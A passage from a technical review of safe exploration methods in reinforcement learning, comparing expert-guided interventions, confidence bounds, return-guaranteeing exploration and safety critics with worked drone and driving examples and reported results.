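The expert's chance of visiting any removed state is at most the sum of its chances of visiting each one, which is at most ξ. Stopping loses at most H points, so the best policy inside the set scores at most ξH points below the expert. In a 100-step task with an allowance of ξ = 0.02, that is 2 of a possible 100 points. If the expert never visits the removed states, the best policy inside the set does at least as well as the expert.

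The bound is relative to the expert, not to the best policy overall. The staircase down the cliff would have h(s) = 0, so removing it would add nothing to the bound, even if a better policy would use it. In the main grid-world experiments the expert was already optimal, so removing states it never visited could not lose any reward. Ainsworth and colleagues also tested experts made worse by added noise, and the results held up well. But noise makes an expert visit extra states, whereas a consistently timid expert would never use the staircase.

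The benefit is faster learning. In a grid world with slippery ice, Ainsworth and colleagues ended an episode whenever the learner entered the half of the states that the expert was least likely to visit. Two standard learners then needed far less experience and ended up performing only slightly worse. The paper reports speedups of an order of magnitude. It cites a regret bound with one term that grows with the square root of the number of states and another that grows with its square, so halving the states divides these terms by only about 1.4 and 4. The bound doesn't include the time saved by ending hopeless episodes early, which may explain much of the remaining speedup.

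Ten recorded expert episodes were enough in one test, but the theorem requires about 1.5 million recordings to guarantee an extra loss of at most 0.1H with 95% confidence for 64 states.

In continuous tasks, the researchers set a minimum and a maximum for each state variable. Learners that control a simulated running cheetah often get stuck flipping it over and scooting along. Stopping the learners at these limits ruled out the flipped-over states, and they converged faster on better policies.

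Another problem with a fixed support set is that a robot can stay inside it by never moving from its starting point. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using a separate set for each time step or limiting how often the robot may visit each state.

They aimed for efficiency and measured reward instead of accidents. An episode can end anywhere in a simulator, but a real drone crashes if it cuts its rotors in mid-air, so a person or an automatic system has to land it.

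### Intervening when an action adds risk

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, check each action before the learner takes it. Their algorithm, SAILR, has a backup policy π_E and an estimate Q_c(s, a) of the discounted chance of an accident if the learner takes action a and the backup policy then takes over. The backup policy acts instead of the learner whenever

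Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, π_E) > η

where Q_c(s, π_E) is the chance of an accident if the backup policy takes over immediately. Suppose a drone is flying near a wall and the backup policy would crash 1% of the time from there. If speeding up first would raise this to 6%, the difference is 0.05. With a threshold η of 0.02, the backup policy takes the controls.

The learner's training data omits the rescue and ends the episode at the action the learner proposed, with a reward of −1. An accident gives a reward of zero, so an intervention is penalized more than an accident. With this setup, the learner can use an ordinary algorithm such as PPO.

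The performance difference lemma gives a safety guarantee during training. An intervention keeps the added risk of each step to at most η, and discounting adds these risks up to at most η/(1 − γ):

accident chance in training ≤ backup policy's accident chance + η/(1 − γ)

With η = 0, the learner and the backup policy together are as safe as the backup policy alone. With γ = 0.99, raising η to 0.001 allows up to ten extra accidents per hundred episodes. Both claims assume that Q_c is exact or errs on the side of caution. If the estimate can be wrong by 0.001 in either direction, the bound rises by another twenty accidents per hundred episodes.

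After training, the learner acts without the backup policy, and the guarantee is much weaker. If the learner earns ε less reward than the best policy in the modified task, the bound on its chance of an accident grows by ε. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward can be as high as 100, so a shortfall of 1% of that maximum gives an ε of 1. The bound is then useless, because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to grow by no more than 0.01, the shortfall would have to be at most 0.01% of the maximum.

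The designer can tighten the bound by raising the penalty for an intervention. A penalty of 10 divides ε by 10 in the bound, but large penalties can make a task harder to learn.

A second result limits the lost reward to 2P/(1 − γ) + ε, where P is the discounted chance that the best policy would trigger an intervention. If P is 1%, the first term is 2 out of a possible 100. If the best route always needs a forbidden action, as with the staircase, the term is 200, which is more than the learner could lose, so the limit provides no guarantee.

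On simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues found that SAILR had far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard constrained methods. Its final policies performed well and were safe without the backup policy.

### An expert beside a learner driver

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes EGPO, a method that also checks actions in advance, but by how likely the expert would be to take them rather than by an estimate of danger. If the expert would give the learner's proposed action a probability below a confidence level η, the expert drives for that step.

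The argument for safety is simplest with a few discrete actions. Suppose that in every state the expert takes unsafe actions at most 1% of the time, and the program accepts only actions that the expert takes there at least 5% of the time. Every accepted action is then safe, because an expert who took an unsafe action 5% of the time would exceed the 1% limit.

For continuous steering, Peng and colleagues prove a looser bound on the discounted number of unsafe steps:

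(ε/(1 − γ)) · (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

Here ε is the chance that the expert takes an unsafe action at any step, and K is the size of the range of accepted actions. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, this comes to 12,000ε. It stays below 0.01 only if the expert takes at most about one unsafe action in 1.2 million steps.

When the expert takes over, the algorithm raises the estimated value of the expert's action and lowers that of the learner's. It also sets a limit on takeovers per episode and penalizes each one, increasing the penalty while the learner is over the limit.

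Peng and colleagues tested EGPO in a driving simulator, with 100 road scenes for training and 50 others for testing. Each collision had a cost of 1. The expert was itself a program, which they had trained for much longer with an adaptive penalty on collisions. The learner had about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. In testing, every policy drove alone:

| Policy | Reached the destination | Cost per episode |
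|---|---|---|
| Expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| CQL, trained on the expert's records | 72% | 0.24 |
| Direct copy of the expert | 57% | 0.13 |
| SAC with an adaptive penalty | 65% | 2.21 |
| PPO with an adaptive penalty | 43% | 1.03 |
| CPO | 21% | 1.71 |

EGPO nearly matched the expert's success rate with fewer than half as many safety violations. The policy that directly copied the expert had fewer accidents but averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for EGPO. EGPO's safety violations stayed close to zero during training, not counting any accidents in the expert's own training.

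The expert had most control at the start, and its takeovers became less frequent as the learner improved. Giving the expert more control than necessary slowed learning. Performance fell as the confidence level rose above 0.05, and at the highest setting the expert did all the driving.

The learner learned mostly from the expert. When Peng and colleagues set the reward to zero, so that only the expert's takeovers guided the learner, it still reached its destination 79% of the time, compared with 85% with the reward.

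In a smaller trial on a single map, a person at the wheel acted as the expert. EGPO reached 90% success after 15,000 steps, with a total training cost (which counts accidents) of 6.14. SAC with an adaptive penalty reached 94%, but needed 185,000 steps and incurred a cost of 452.5. EGPO used about a twelfth of the steps and had about a sixth of the accidents per step. A policy trained to imitate 15,000 steps of the person's driving never reached the destination.

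### Learners that rely on rescue

The limit on takeovers was essential to EGPO. Without it, the learner steered for the edge of the road, and the expert had to take over almost constantly. The reward depended on where the car went, regardless of who was driving, so the learner could easily earn it by making the expert take over. When the learner drove alone in tests, it left the road every time, and its success rate was zero.

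Training records would not have shown this problem, because the car drove well as long as the expert was there. To detect it, developers have to test the learner alone, which is dangerous outside a simulator. It is also a warning if the expert's rate of takeovers stays high.

SAILR removes the incentive by ending the learner's record at the intervention, so the learner gets no credit for anything the backup policy earns afterwards. This works only if every state has at least one action that doesn't trigger an intervention. Otherwise, a large reward on the way to a state where intervention is certain might outweigh the penalty. Wagener and colleagues prove that their rule always leaves such an action when the backup policy uses the same actions as the learner, but an external kill switch needs an extra assumption.

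PI-SRL reduces reliance on the teacher by storing the teacher's actions as new cases when an episode goes well, so the learner can handle those states itself the next time.

### A guide trained before the task is known

An expert driver already knows the task the learner is trying to master. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) introduces SaGui, a method for preparing an expert before anyone has chosen the task. SaGui trains this expert, called the *guide*, in a laboratory or simulator where accidents are acceptable. The guide receives the cost signal but no task reward. Instead, it earns a reward for the distance it moves at each step, subject to the cost budget. A guide that only acted as randomly as the budget allowed was also safe, but it covered much less ground.

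When the task becomes known, a new policy, the student, starts to learn it. In the more successful version, the student acts until a step incurs any cost, and then the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. The student learns from both parts of the episode, with a correction for the steps that the guide chose. The algorithm also adds a KL penalty for departing from the guide and strengthens it when the student exceeds the cost budget.

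The researchers compared SaGui with five other methods on three navigation tasks in which simulated robots avoid obstacles, with ten runs of each. Only EGPO and this version of SaGui stayed within the budget throughout training. Reducing the guide's share of control on a fixed schedule was less safe. Standard algorithms that started with a safe policy, learned on the guide's task, also failed to stay safe while learning the new task.

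The student and the guide both had to collect data. The student didn't learn a safe and effective policy from the guide's data alone, and when it collected all the data itself, it broke the limit early in training, although its final policy was safe.

EGPO's expert was trained on the actual task, and its combined policy earned high rewards from the start. But its learner was unsafe when it acted alone, while SaGui's student was safe. This finding conflicts with the driving results. However, the tasks differed, and Yang and colleagues describe their version of EGPO as learning only from the expert's demonstrations, whereas the original learner also learned from its own driving. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence about the original method.

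The guide remains safe in the real task only if the same behaviour incurs the same costs there as in the laboratory. The results also exclude the accidents and experience involved in training the guide, although one guide can be reused for many students.

### Late triggers and experts that cannot recover

SaGui switches control to the guide after harm has already occurred. This is acceptable when the budget covers a whole episode and each mistake is small. With a budget of 25, a robot can bump into a vase, hand control to the guide and still finish well within the limit. But if a drone's first mistake is a crash that wrecks it, switching to the guide can't help.

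PI-SRL reacts earlier, but only after the learner has entered an unknown state. SAILR and EGPO check each action in advance, but this can still be too late if the expert needs time to bring the system back to safety. A drone that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 40 metres from 20 metres per second, so handing over control 15 metres from a wall would prevent a crash only at the lower speed.

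Peng and colleagues tried such a rule, which called the expert when the car was too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. The learner's success rate fell from 85% to 57%, and its cost rose from 0.56 to 0.91. They attribute this to the difficulty of writing rules for every dangerous situation. An accurate Q_c avoids the braking problem because it predicts what will happen if the backup policy takes over after the proposed action. At 20 metres per second, the predicted risk would start to rise more than 40 metres from the wall.

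Returning control to the expert in time helps little if the expert can't handle the state it takes over in. EGPO's theorem assumes that the expert is reliable in every state, including those that only a bad driver would reach. García and Fernández require only that their teacher's actions in unknown states be safer than random ones, which reduces accidents but doesn't rule them out.

When Peng and colleagues replaced their expert with versions that reached the destination only 60% or 30% of the time, training accidents increased and the learner received less reward. They suspect that a poor expert intervenes erratically, which disrupts learning.

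SAILR's guarantee requires the backup policy to be safe only from the starting states. Suppose a drone's rotor fails and the backup policy can't land on the remaining three. The chance of a crash is then close to 1 whatever the learner does next, so the difference between the two estimates is close to zero and the learner keeps control. A rule based on total risk would hand control to the backup policy, which would crash. SAILR's rule lets the learner look for a way to land, though the drone will probably crash many times before the learner finds one.

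### Replaying a known path and exploring from its end

Some tasks require a long sequence of correct actions before the learner reaches anything new to try, and even occasional random actions are likely to break the sequence. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration* (Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis, 2026) proposes that the learner repeat the path it knows and explore from where it ends. A walking robot that has mastered one step would take that step, then experiment with the next.

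The ADEU method monitors uncertainty in the current state. The learner draws its action from a distribution centred on its usual choice, with a spread that grows with uncertainty. The method does not switch suddenly or hand control to an expert. One measure of uncertainty is 1/(β√n(s)), where n(s) counts visits to the state and β is a constant. On this measure, a state visited 10,000 times has a hundredth of the uncertainty of a state visited once.

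ADEU experiments most where the learner knows least. This protects the progress the learner has made along the path, but it does not make the unknown states safe. PI-SRL instead experiments in known states and hands control to the teacher in unknown ones.

Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis therefore added a second version, whose spread shrinks as the expected cost of a state rises, and a third that combines both influences. They tested all three on a grid of 1,500 by 1,500 squares, with some squares marked as unsafe:

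| Exploration rule | Mean reward | Highest reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 210 | 739 | 0.34 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar states | 267 | 780 | 0.55 |
| Highest plausible value (UCB) | 12,605 | 65,687 | 0.10 |
| ADEU, uncertainty only | 59,865 | 104,487 | 0.01 |
| ADEU, expected cost only | 7 | 7 | 0.00 |
| ADEU, both | 19,255 | 85,087 | 0.00 |

Adding the expected cost reduced violations from 0.01 per episode to zero but cut the mean reward by two thirds. Using the expected cost alone left the learner with almost no reward, because it moved at random wherever it predicted no harm and never got far along the path.

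The ADEU learners started with a safe policy for the squares next to the unsafe ones. Unless the other learners had the same start, part of the difference in violations comes from this preparation rather than the exploration rule. The grid also suits ADEU because one action in each state earns the highest immediate reward and leads to the best next state, so a learner that has found it can stop exploring there. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis prove their result on efficient exploration for tasks of this kind. Some version of ADEU still earned the highest mean reward in each of six simulated robot tasks that lack this property. On the humanoid, the best version averaged 512, compared with 86 for constant noise.

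Replaying a path can also preserve its faults. To correct them, ADEU runs some episodes with constant noise throughout, so those episodes lose the protection of the known path.

The version that combines uncertainty and cost has to learn the cost from experience. In a state the learner has never visited, its uncertainty is highest and it has no data on the cost. If the cost estimate starts out low, the formula produces the most random behaviour in such states, and there is no teacher to take over.

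## Exploring by uncertainty or by the best estimate

A band determines which actions a learner may try, but not which of them it should try next. A greedy learner picks the action with the best estimate, regardless of how much data supports each estimate.

Suppose a drone can approach a landing pad at 4, 5 or 9 m/s, and each landing earns a reward between 0 and 1. The expert's records contain 1,000 approaches at 4 m/s with an average reward of 0.50, 400 at 5 m/s with an average of 0.52, and only 4 at 9 m/s with an average of 0.48. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard errors of the averages are about 0.01, 0.015 and 0.15. The first two averages must be close to the true values, but the true average at 9 m/s could easily be 0.35 or 0.65.

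### Five rules for choosing

A greedy learner approaches at 5 m/s every time. It would try 9 m/s only if the averages for both slower speeds fell below 0.48, which will probably never happen. If the fast approach is really worth 0.65, the learner loses 0.13 on every landing.

Epsilon-greedy with 10% random actions splits the random landings evenly among the three speeds, so the learner tries 9 m/s about once in 30 landings. It needs about 3,000 landings to collect 100 trials at that speed. In the same period, it also uses about 100 random landings on 4 m/s, where it has almost nothing left to learn.

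*Upper confidence bounds* (UCB) direct the trials to where data are scarce. The learner adds a bonus to each average and takes the action with the highest total:

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of trials of the action and t is the number of trials of all actions. The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of n trials falls short of the true value by more than c is at most e^(−2nc²). Setting c to the bonus makes this chance at most t^(−4), so the average plus the bonus is almost certainly above the true value. Acting on the highest value still consistent with the data is called *optimism*.

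*Thompson sampling* draws a value for each action from the learner's current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. *Information-seeking* exploration takes the action expected to reduce uncertainty the most, regardless of its reward.

| Approach | Average reward | Trials | Bonus | Average plus bonus | Chance under Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 7% |
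| 5 m/s | 0.52 | 400 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 53% |
| 9 m/s | 0.48 | 4 | 1.90 | 2.38 | 39% |

UCB selects 9 m/s by a wide margin. The total for that speed, 2.38, is higher than any possible reward because four trials leave the estimate very uncertain. If the average stays at 0.48, UCB keeps choosing 9 m/s for about 270 more landings before it returns to 5 m/s. Thompson sampling tries 9 m/s less often, in 39% of landings at first and in about one in ten once there are 100 trials.

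An information-seeking learner also starts with 9 m/s, because another trial there reduces the uncertainty about 90 times as much as another at 5 m/s. Even after the fast approach turns out to be mediocre, the learner evens out the number of trials across all three speeds and then keeps dividing its landings among them. This suits a learner that has to map its surroundings, but not one that has to land well.

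### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

An action can have the highest estimated value because it is good or because its trials were lucky, so a learner that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick actions it has overestimated. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.50, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.15. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 0.73. Algorithms that estimate long-run values often use the highest estimate for the next state to calculate the value of the current one, so the error spreads to earlier states.

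A greedy learner tends to correct its overestimates, because it takes the overestimated action and the new data soon lower the estimate. It doesn't correct an underestimate that has made it stop taking an action, because it gets no more data on that action.

When the learner estimates harm, the same selection effect makes dangerous actions look safe. Suppose each of ten actions damages the drone 10% of the time, and the learner has tried each one 20 times. There is a 73% chance that at least one action has caused no damage so far. A learner that prefers the lowest observed damage rate will choose such an action, and will still damage the drone in one landing out of ten. More trials correct the estimate here too, but the learner may lose a drone with each correction.

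### Uncertain rewards and uncertain harm

Suppose the drone may use an approach only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of damage is at most 5%, and that none of the recorded landings caused damage. With n landings and no damage, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.3% at 4 m/s, 0.75% at 5 m/s and 53% at 9 m/s. UCB would select the 9 m/s approach, which has the fewest recorded landings, but the drone may not use it because its bound is above the 5% limit.

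If the learner could assess the fast approach only by flying it, it could never start, because it would need 59 landings without damage to bring the bound down to the 5% required before the first. It needs some way to infer the danger of one action from trials of another. Suppose engineers know that each extra metre per second raises the chance of damage by at most two percentage points. The data at 5 m/s then limit the chance at 9 m/s to 0.75 + 8 = 8.75%, which is still too high, but they limit the chance at 7 m/s to 4.75%, so the learner may try that speed. After 300 landings at 7 m/s without damage, the bound there is 1%, which lowers the bound at 9 m/s to 5% and allows the learner to try the fast approach.

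The argument fails if damage rises faster with speed than the engineers believe. A real algorithm also needs all its bounds to hold at once, so each bound must be wider and the wait is longer.

An optimistic learner may also give up on 7 m/s too early, because its bonus reflects what it might earn at that speed but not what those landings would reveal about 9 m/s. If landings at 7 m/s earn 0.50 on average, UCB chooses them for a little over 300 flights, just long enough to unlock 9 m/s. If they earn 0.40, UCB returns to 5 m/s after about 155 flights.

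The learner should therefore treat uncertainty about reward and uncertainty about harm in opposite ways. Overrating a reward wastes some landings before the learner corrects itself, but underrating a danger may lose the drone. So the learner should choose actions by assuming the highest reward and the greatest harm consistent with the data. Wendl and colleagues turn this combination into a full algorithm.

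### Exploring only where return is possible

Most exploration methods with proven efficiency assume *ergodicity*, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that physical systems are rarely ergodic. A crashed helicopter can't take off again by itself, and once a learner is stuck, the proof of efficiency no longer applies.

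Their remedy is to require that the learner could always be called home. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy π_r such that

average over recall times T of P(π_r reaches s_0 from s_T) ≥ δ

where s_0 is the home state and s_T is the state in which the recall finds the learner. The average also covers every version of the environment that the learner still considers possible. With δ = 0.98, a learner called back at a random moment gets home with a probability of at least 98%.

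The requirement applies to whole policies because a list of safe states isn't enough. In an example from Moldovan and Abbeel, a safe and an unsafe policy take the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do afterwards. Knowing that some way back exists isn't enough either. If the exit is on the left in half of the possible worlds and on the right in the other half, the learner needs a single return policy that works even when the learner doesn't know which side the exit is on.

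Averaging the possible worlds into one model is also unsafe. For example, a door might be either permanently locked or permanently unlocked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push has an independent 50% chance of opening the door, so the chance that it opens within ten pushes is 99.9%. In reality, the learner has a 50% chance of being trapped.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so their method uses a stricter test that can be computed efficiently. It plans in the averaged model but subtracts a penalty wherever the outcome of a move is uncertain. In their grid worlds, a move that succeeds with probability q has a penalty of 2q(1 − q), which is zero for a certain outcome and 0.5 for an even chance. Every policy that passes the test is δ-safe, but the test also rejects some δ-safe policies. On one map, the method estimated a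 40% chance of being unable to return when the real chance was 20%.

In those grid worlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5. An explorer can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of adjacent squares. The comparison explorer was a version of R-MAX, an algorithm that adds a bonus to poorly known transitions. Here the bonus grew with the number of unknown squares a move would reveal. This explorer dropped into a pit on its third move and got stuck before seeing the whole map. The safe explorer at first avoided a diagonal move because it had seen no way back, then made it after seeing more of the map.

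The trapped explorer that Moldovan and Abbeel describe as greedy was maximizing exploration bonuses, not estimated reward. Its failure is evidence against seeking uncertainty without a safety limit, but we can infer little from it about a learner that sticks with the best-known action. In randomly generated grids, adding the safety limit even increased the share of squares explored, because a trapped explorer discovers nothing more.

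A second experiment simulated a rover on a map of 2 square kilometres of Mars, where it could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. The bonus was information-seeking and approximated how much each move would reduce uncertainty about the terrain. After 15,000 steps, the total reduction, measured as entropy, was:

| Required chance of return | Information gained |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
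| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 98% limit to the averaged model did as badly, as the door example suggests. The proper limit took about 5.9 seconds of computation per step at 98%, compared with 1.6 seconds for unrestricted exploration. At 100%, the rover could not explore. At 70%, it learned eleven times as much as the unrestricted rover, but that limit allows a 30% chance of losing the rover, which few operators would accept.

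The method assumes that neighbouring states resemble each other, so the rover can judge a slope before driving onto it. The inference from 7 to 9 metres per second works the same way. But the limit concerns only whether the learner can return, so a rover that drives over another instrument and comes back still satisfies it.

These experiments do not include an expert, but an earlier version of the work, also titled *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, does. In it, Moldovan and Abbeel start from a helicopter given a few expert demonstrations of a manoeuvre. They want it to try variations on the demonstrations, with a low but non-zero chance of crashing.

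### When greedy learning is enough

Seven years before the Mars experiment, Abbeel had argued that such a helicopter need not explore deliberately at all. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, propose the following procedure:

1. A teacher demonstrates the task, and the program records the flights.
2. The program fits a model of the helicopter's dynamics to all the data so far and finds the best policy according to that model.
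3. It flies that policy. If the result is about as good as the teacher's, it stops. Otherwise it adds the new flights to the data and returns to step 2.

The program always flies the policy it currently estimates to be best. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with high probability, it reaches a policy no more than a chosen margin worse than the teacher's in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

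The proof assumes enough demonstrations for the model to predict the teacher's performance accurately, and to keep doing so as other data come in. The program selects a policy that performs at least as well as the teacher's in the model, because it could have selected the teacher's. If that policy then flies worse than the teacher's, the model must have overestimated it. That can happen only if the policy visits states where the model is wrong, so the failed flight supplies data about those states. Such failures can happen only a limited number of times.

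A greedy learner can miss a good action that it has underestimated. The demonstrations make up for this weakness because they keep the learner from underestimating the expert by much, so it doesn't settle for anything clearly worse than the expert, though it may still miss everything better. In the landing example, the greedy learner never tries 9 m/s, but it satisfies the theorem because it lands about as well as the expert.

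The result also requires a known reward function, so that only the dynamics are uncertain, and a program that can repeat the task from the start after a failure. The demonstrations have to cover a good policy thoroughly. For a problem with 25 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a maximum reward of 1 per step, the theorem requires about 600 trillion demonstrations for the program to come within 1 point of the teacher with 95% confidence. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

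The proof does not guarantee that the failed flights are safe, so Abbeel and Ng support that claim with experience. None of the many dozens of greedy policies they had flown had deliberately jerked their helicopter about. Their first crash happened when a human pilot explored the limits of the controls so aggressively that the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about learning what is dangerous. The learner starts with a fixed policy that may be unsafe and is meant to change it as little as possible. In each state, it considers the actions it estimates to be safe and takes the one closest to the original policy's action.

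Suppose the original policy drives at 10 metres per second through a bend where anything above 7 ends in a crash. The nearest safe speed is 7. The learner has to recognize that speeds above 7 and up to 13 are unsafe, because they are at least as close to 10 as 7 is. It doesn't need to learn whether 20 is safe. Massiani and colleagues call the unsafe actions that the learner must rule out the *critical set*, and show that the learner finds the best safe correction if it excludes this set and keeps the correct action. A greedy learner keeps trying actions in the critical set until it has excluded them all, so it needs no separate exploration.

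The experiment used a simulated hovercraft with one state variable and one control. After 20 short episodes and 196 samples, the learned policy differed from the ideal correction by an average of 2% of the control range. The learner had still missed 43% of the safe combinations of state and action, but this had little effect on the correction. When the original policy chose its actions at random, every boundary mattered, so the learner had to map nearly all of the safe set.

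The learner entered the failure set four times on the way, last in episode 15, and the simulator reset it each time. The method therefore learns safety by failing, and it assumes deterministic dynamics and an original policy that never changes. Massiani and colleagues note that if the policy improves during training, the critical set changes too, and they leave open how much exploration that requires.

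Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a learner that treats its estimates as correct and follows the policy that would then be best under a KL penalty. They call this greedy, but the learner still samples its actions at random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty weight is α, every action stays at least e^(−1/α) times as likely as under the reference policy, so the learner keeps trying every action that the reference policy takes. They prove that, without any bonus for uncertainty, the learner's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

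Regret here is relative to the best policy under the penalty, which also stays close to the reference. If the 9 m/s approach is worth 0.65 and the penalty weight is 1, that policy uses it in only 0.33% of landings, compared with the expert's 0.28%. A learner that hardly ever tries the fast approach therefore has almost no regret, though it scores 0.13 less per landing than a drone that always flies fast.

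The advantage fades as the penalty weakens. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) gives a regret bound for sampling from the estimates that contains the factor (1/α)e^(2/α), which is 7.4 when the penalty weight α is 1 and about 110,000 when it is 0.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that this sampling has a better guarantee than explicit optimism under a strong penalty, but a worse one under a weak penalty. These are upper bounds, so they don't show which method would get more reward on a given task. Both papers also assume that actions don't affect later rounds, so no action can lead into a trap.

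Greedy learning makes sense when the expert is nearly as good as the designer needs, or when the band is so narrow that little inside it could be much better than the expert. Seeking uncertainty is most justified when the expert is safe but mediocre and the band is wide.

### When the measure of uncertainty is wrong

A learner that explores where it is uncertain needs a good measure of its uncertainty. The bonus √(2 ln t / n) can be computed from counts of trials alone, but in large tasks the learner has to estimate its uncertainty from a model. The neural networks that Rudner and colleagues fitted to demonstrations gave their lowest uncertainty estimates where they had no data. A learner guided by such a network would get no bonus for exploring there, and a cost bound based on the network would permit actions that nobody had tried.

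*Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists several practical estimators, including Gaussian processes and networks that score how novel a state is. None of them automatically gives an upper bound on the model's error, so the designer has to calibrate the estimate for each task, for instance by comparing it with errors on data held back from training and adding a safety margin.

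Another problem is noise that no amount of data removes. Suppose gusts at one landing site make the reward for each landing 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25, so a learner that gets a bonus for prediction error will keep returning to this site forever. After n landings, its uncertainty about the *average* reward there has a variance of 0.25/n, or 0.000025 after 10,000 landings. A bonus based on this epistemic uncertainty fades, as it should. But a learner that measures only prediction error can't easily distinguish a noisy site from one it hasn't yet learned to predict.

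### Parking at the edge of the known region

Even with a perfect measure of uncertainty, a learner may stop exploring as soon as it reaches the edge of the states familiar from its data. Roknilamouki and colleagues consider a policy that trains on old data and a simulator, then gathers new data in the real world without further updates. They want the policy to visit moderately uncertain states, which are unfamiliar enough to be informative but close enough to known states that it can recover.

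The obvious method, giving a bonus to every state at the chosen level of uncertainty, leads the policy to travel to one such state and stay there, collecting the bonus at every step. Roknilamouki and colleagues call this *parking*. A learner that updated its uncertainty would move on as the bonus shrank, but a fixed policy keeps earning the full bonus.

Their remedy pays for movement instead of position. If U(s) is the uncertainty of a state, U_mid is the chosen level and Δs is the step the learner takes, the extra reward is

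a(s) ⟨∇U(s), Δs⟩ + b(s) ⟨W∇U(s), Δs⟩

The gradient ∇U(s) points in the direction in which uncertainty rises fastest, and the angle brackets measure how far the step goes in a given direction. The weight a(s) is tanh(U_mid − U(s)). It is positive when uncertainty is below U_mid, so the first term rewards steps towards higher uncertainty, and negative above U_mid, so the term rewards steps back. The matrix W rotates the gradient by a right angle, so the second term rewards movement along the edge. Its weight b(s) is 1 − |tanh(U(s) − U_mid)|, which is highest at the edge, where U(s) = U_mid. If U_mid is 0.5, a learner at an uncertainty of 0.3 has an a(s) of about 0.20 and a b(s) of about 0.80, and one at 0.5 has weights of 0 and 1.

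The first term can't keep the learner moving by itself. Uncertainty is constant along the edge, so the learner's reward for going around it comes from the rotation, not the gradient.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, the policy with this reward circled the uncertain region and seldom entered it. A policy with the position bonus jittered back and forth within one small cluster. When Roknilamouki and colleagues added a goal, the first policy circled before heading for the goal near the end of the episode, while the second went almost straight to it.

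The test is a proof of concept that used a formula to calculate the exact uncertainty. In two dimensions, an edge is a curve, and the learner can follow it only clockwise or anticlockwise. In higher dimensions there are infinitely many ways to rotate, and Roknilamouki and colleagues warn that the learner may settle into one narrow orbit and leave the rest of the edge unexplored. They suggest varying the rotation between runs. The method also uses uncertainty as a stand-in for danger. A familiar cliff has low uncertainty, so only the ordinary task reward or a separate cost limit would keep the learner away from it.

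### Caution only where data are scarce

A direct estimate of danger can be biased toward caution. A *safety critic* is a network that predicts the future harm from an action, and *pessimism* about harm means raising its predictions. The method in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) does this during training by raising the predicted chance of failure for actions the current policy would take and lowering it for actions in the recorded data. A learner that uses the inflated predictions avoids many dangerous actions but also many harmless ones.

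In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that inflating predicted costs too widely also flattens the differences between them. A learner improves by following the slope of the predicted cost away from danger, which it can't do if every nearby action looks equally bad.

The Uncertain Safety Critic adds more caution when uncertainty is higher. It scores how unusual each recorded action is for the network, using the gradient of the prediction with respect to the network's weights. In the simplest case, where n recorded examples all have the same gradient of length 1, the score u is about 1/n, so it can serve as a trial count when states never repeat. The weight on pessimism is ln(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above average. An action with u = 1 and an above-average predicted cost gets a weight of 1.39, while a familiar action with u = 0.01 and a low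 predicted cost gets 0.01.

After each update, the method also moves the predicted costs of the most uncertain examples towards those of similar examples with low uncertainty. This resembles inferring the danger at 9 m/s from landings at 7 m/s, but without the engineers' limit on how fast danger can rise. It gives a plausible estimate rather than a worst case, and the averaging could hide a hazard confined to a small unexplored area.

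Bethell and colleagues compared the method with other safety critics and with a standard algorithm that ignores cost. Each entry gives the average reward, then the average cost per episode:

| Task | No safety limit | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to goals, more hazards | 8.74 / 5.36 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| Press buttons, fewer hazards | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
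| Press buttons, more hazards | 7.51 / 10.30 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Reach with a robot arm | −4.36 / 8.19 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| Run within a speed limit | 5.71 / 21.82 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

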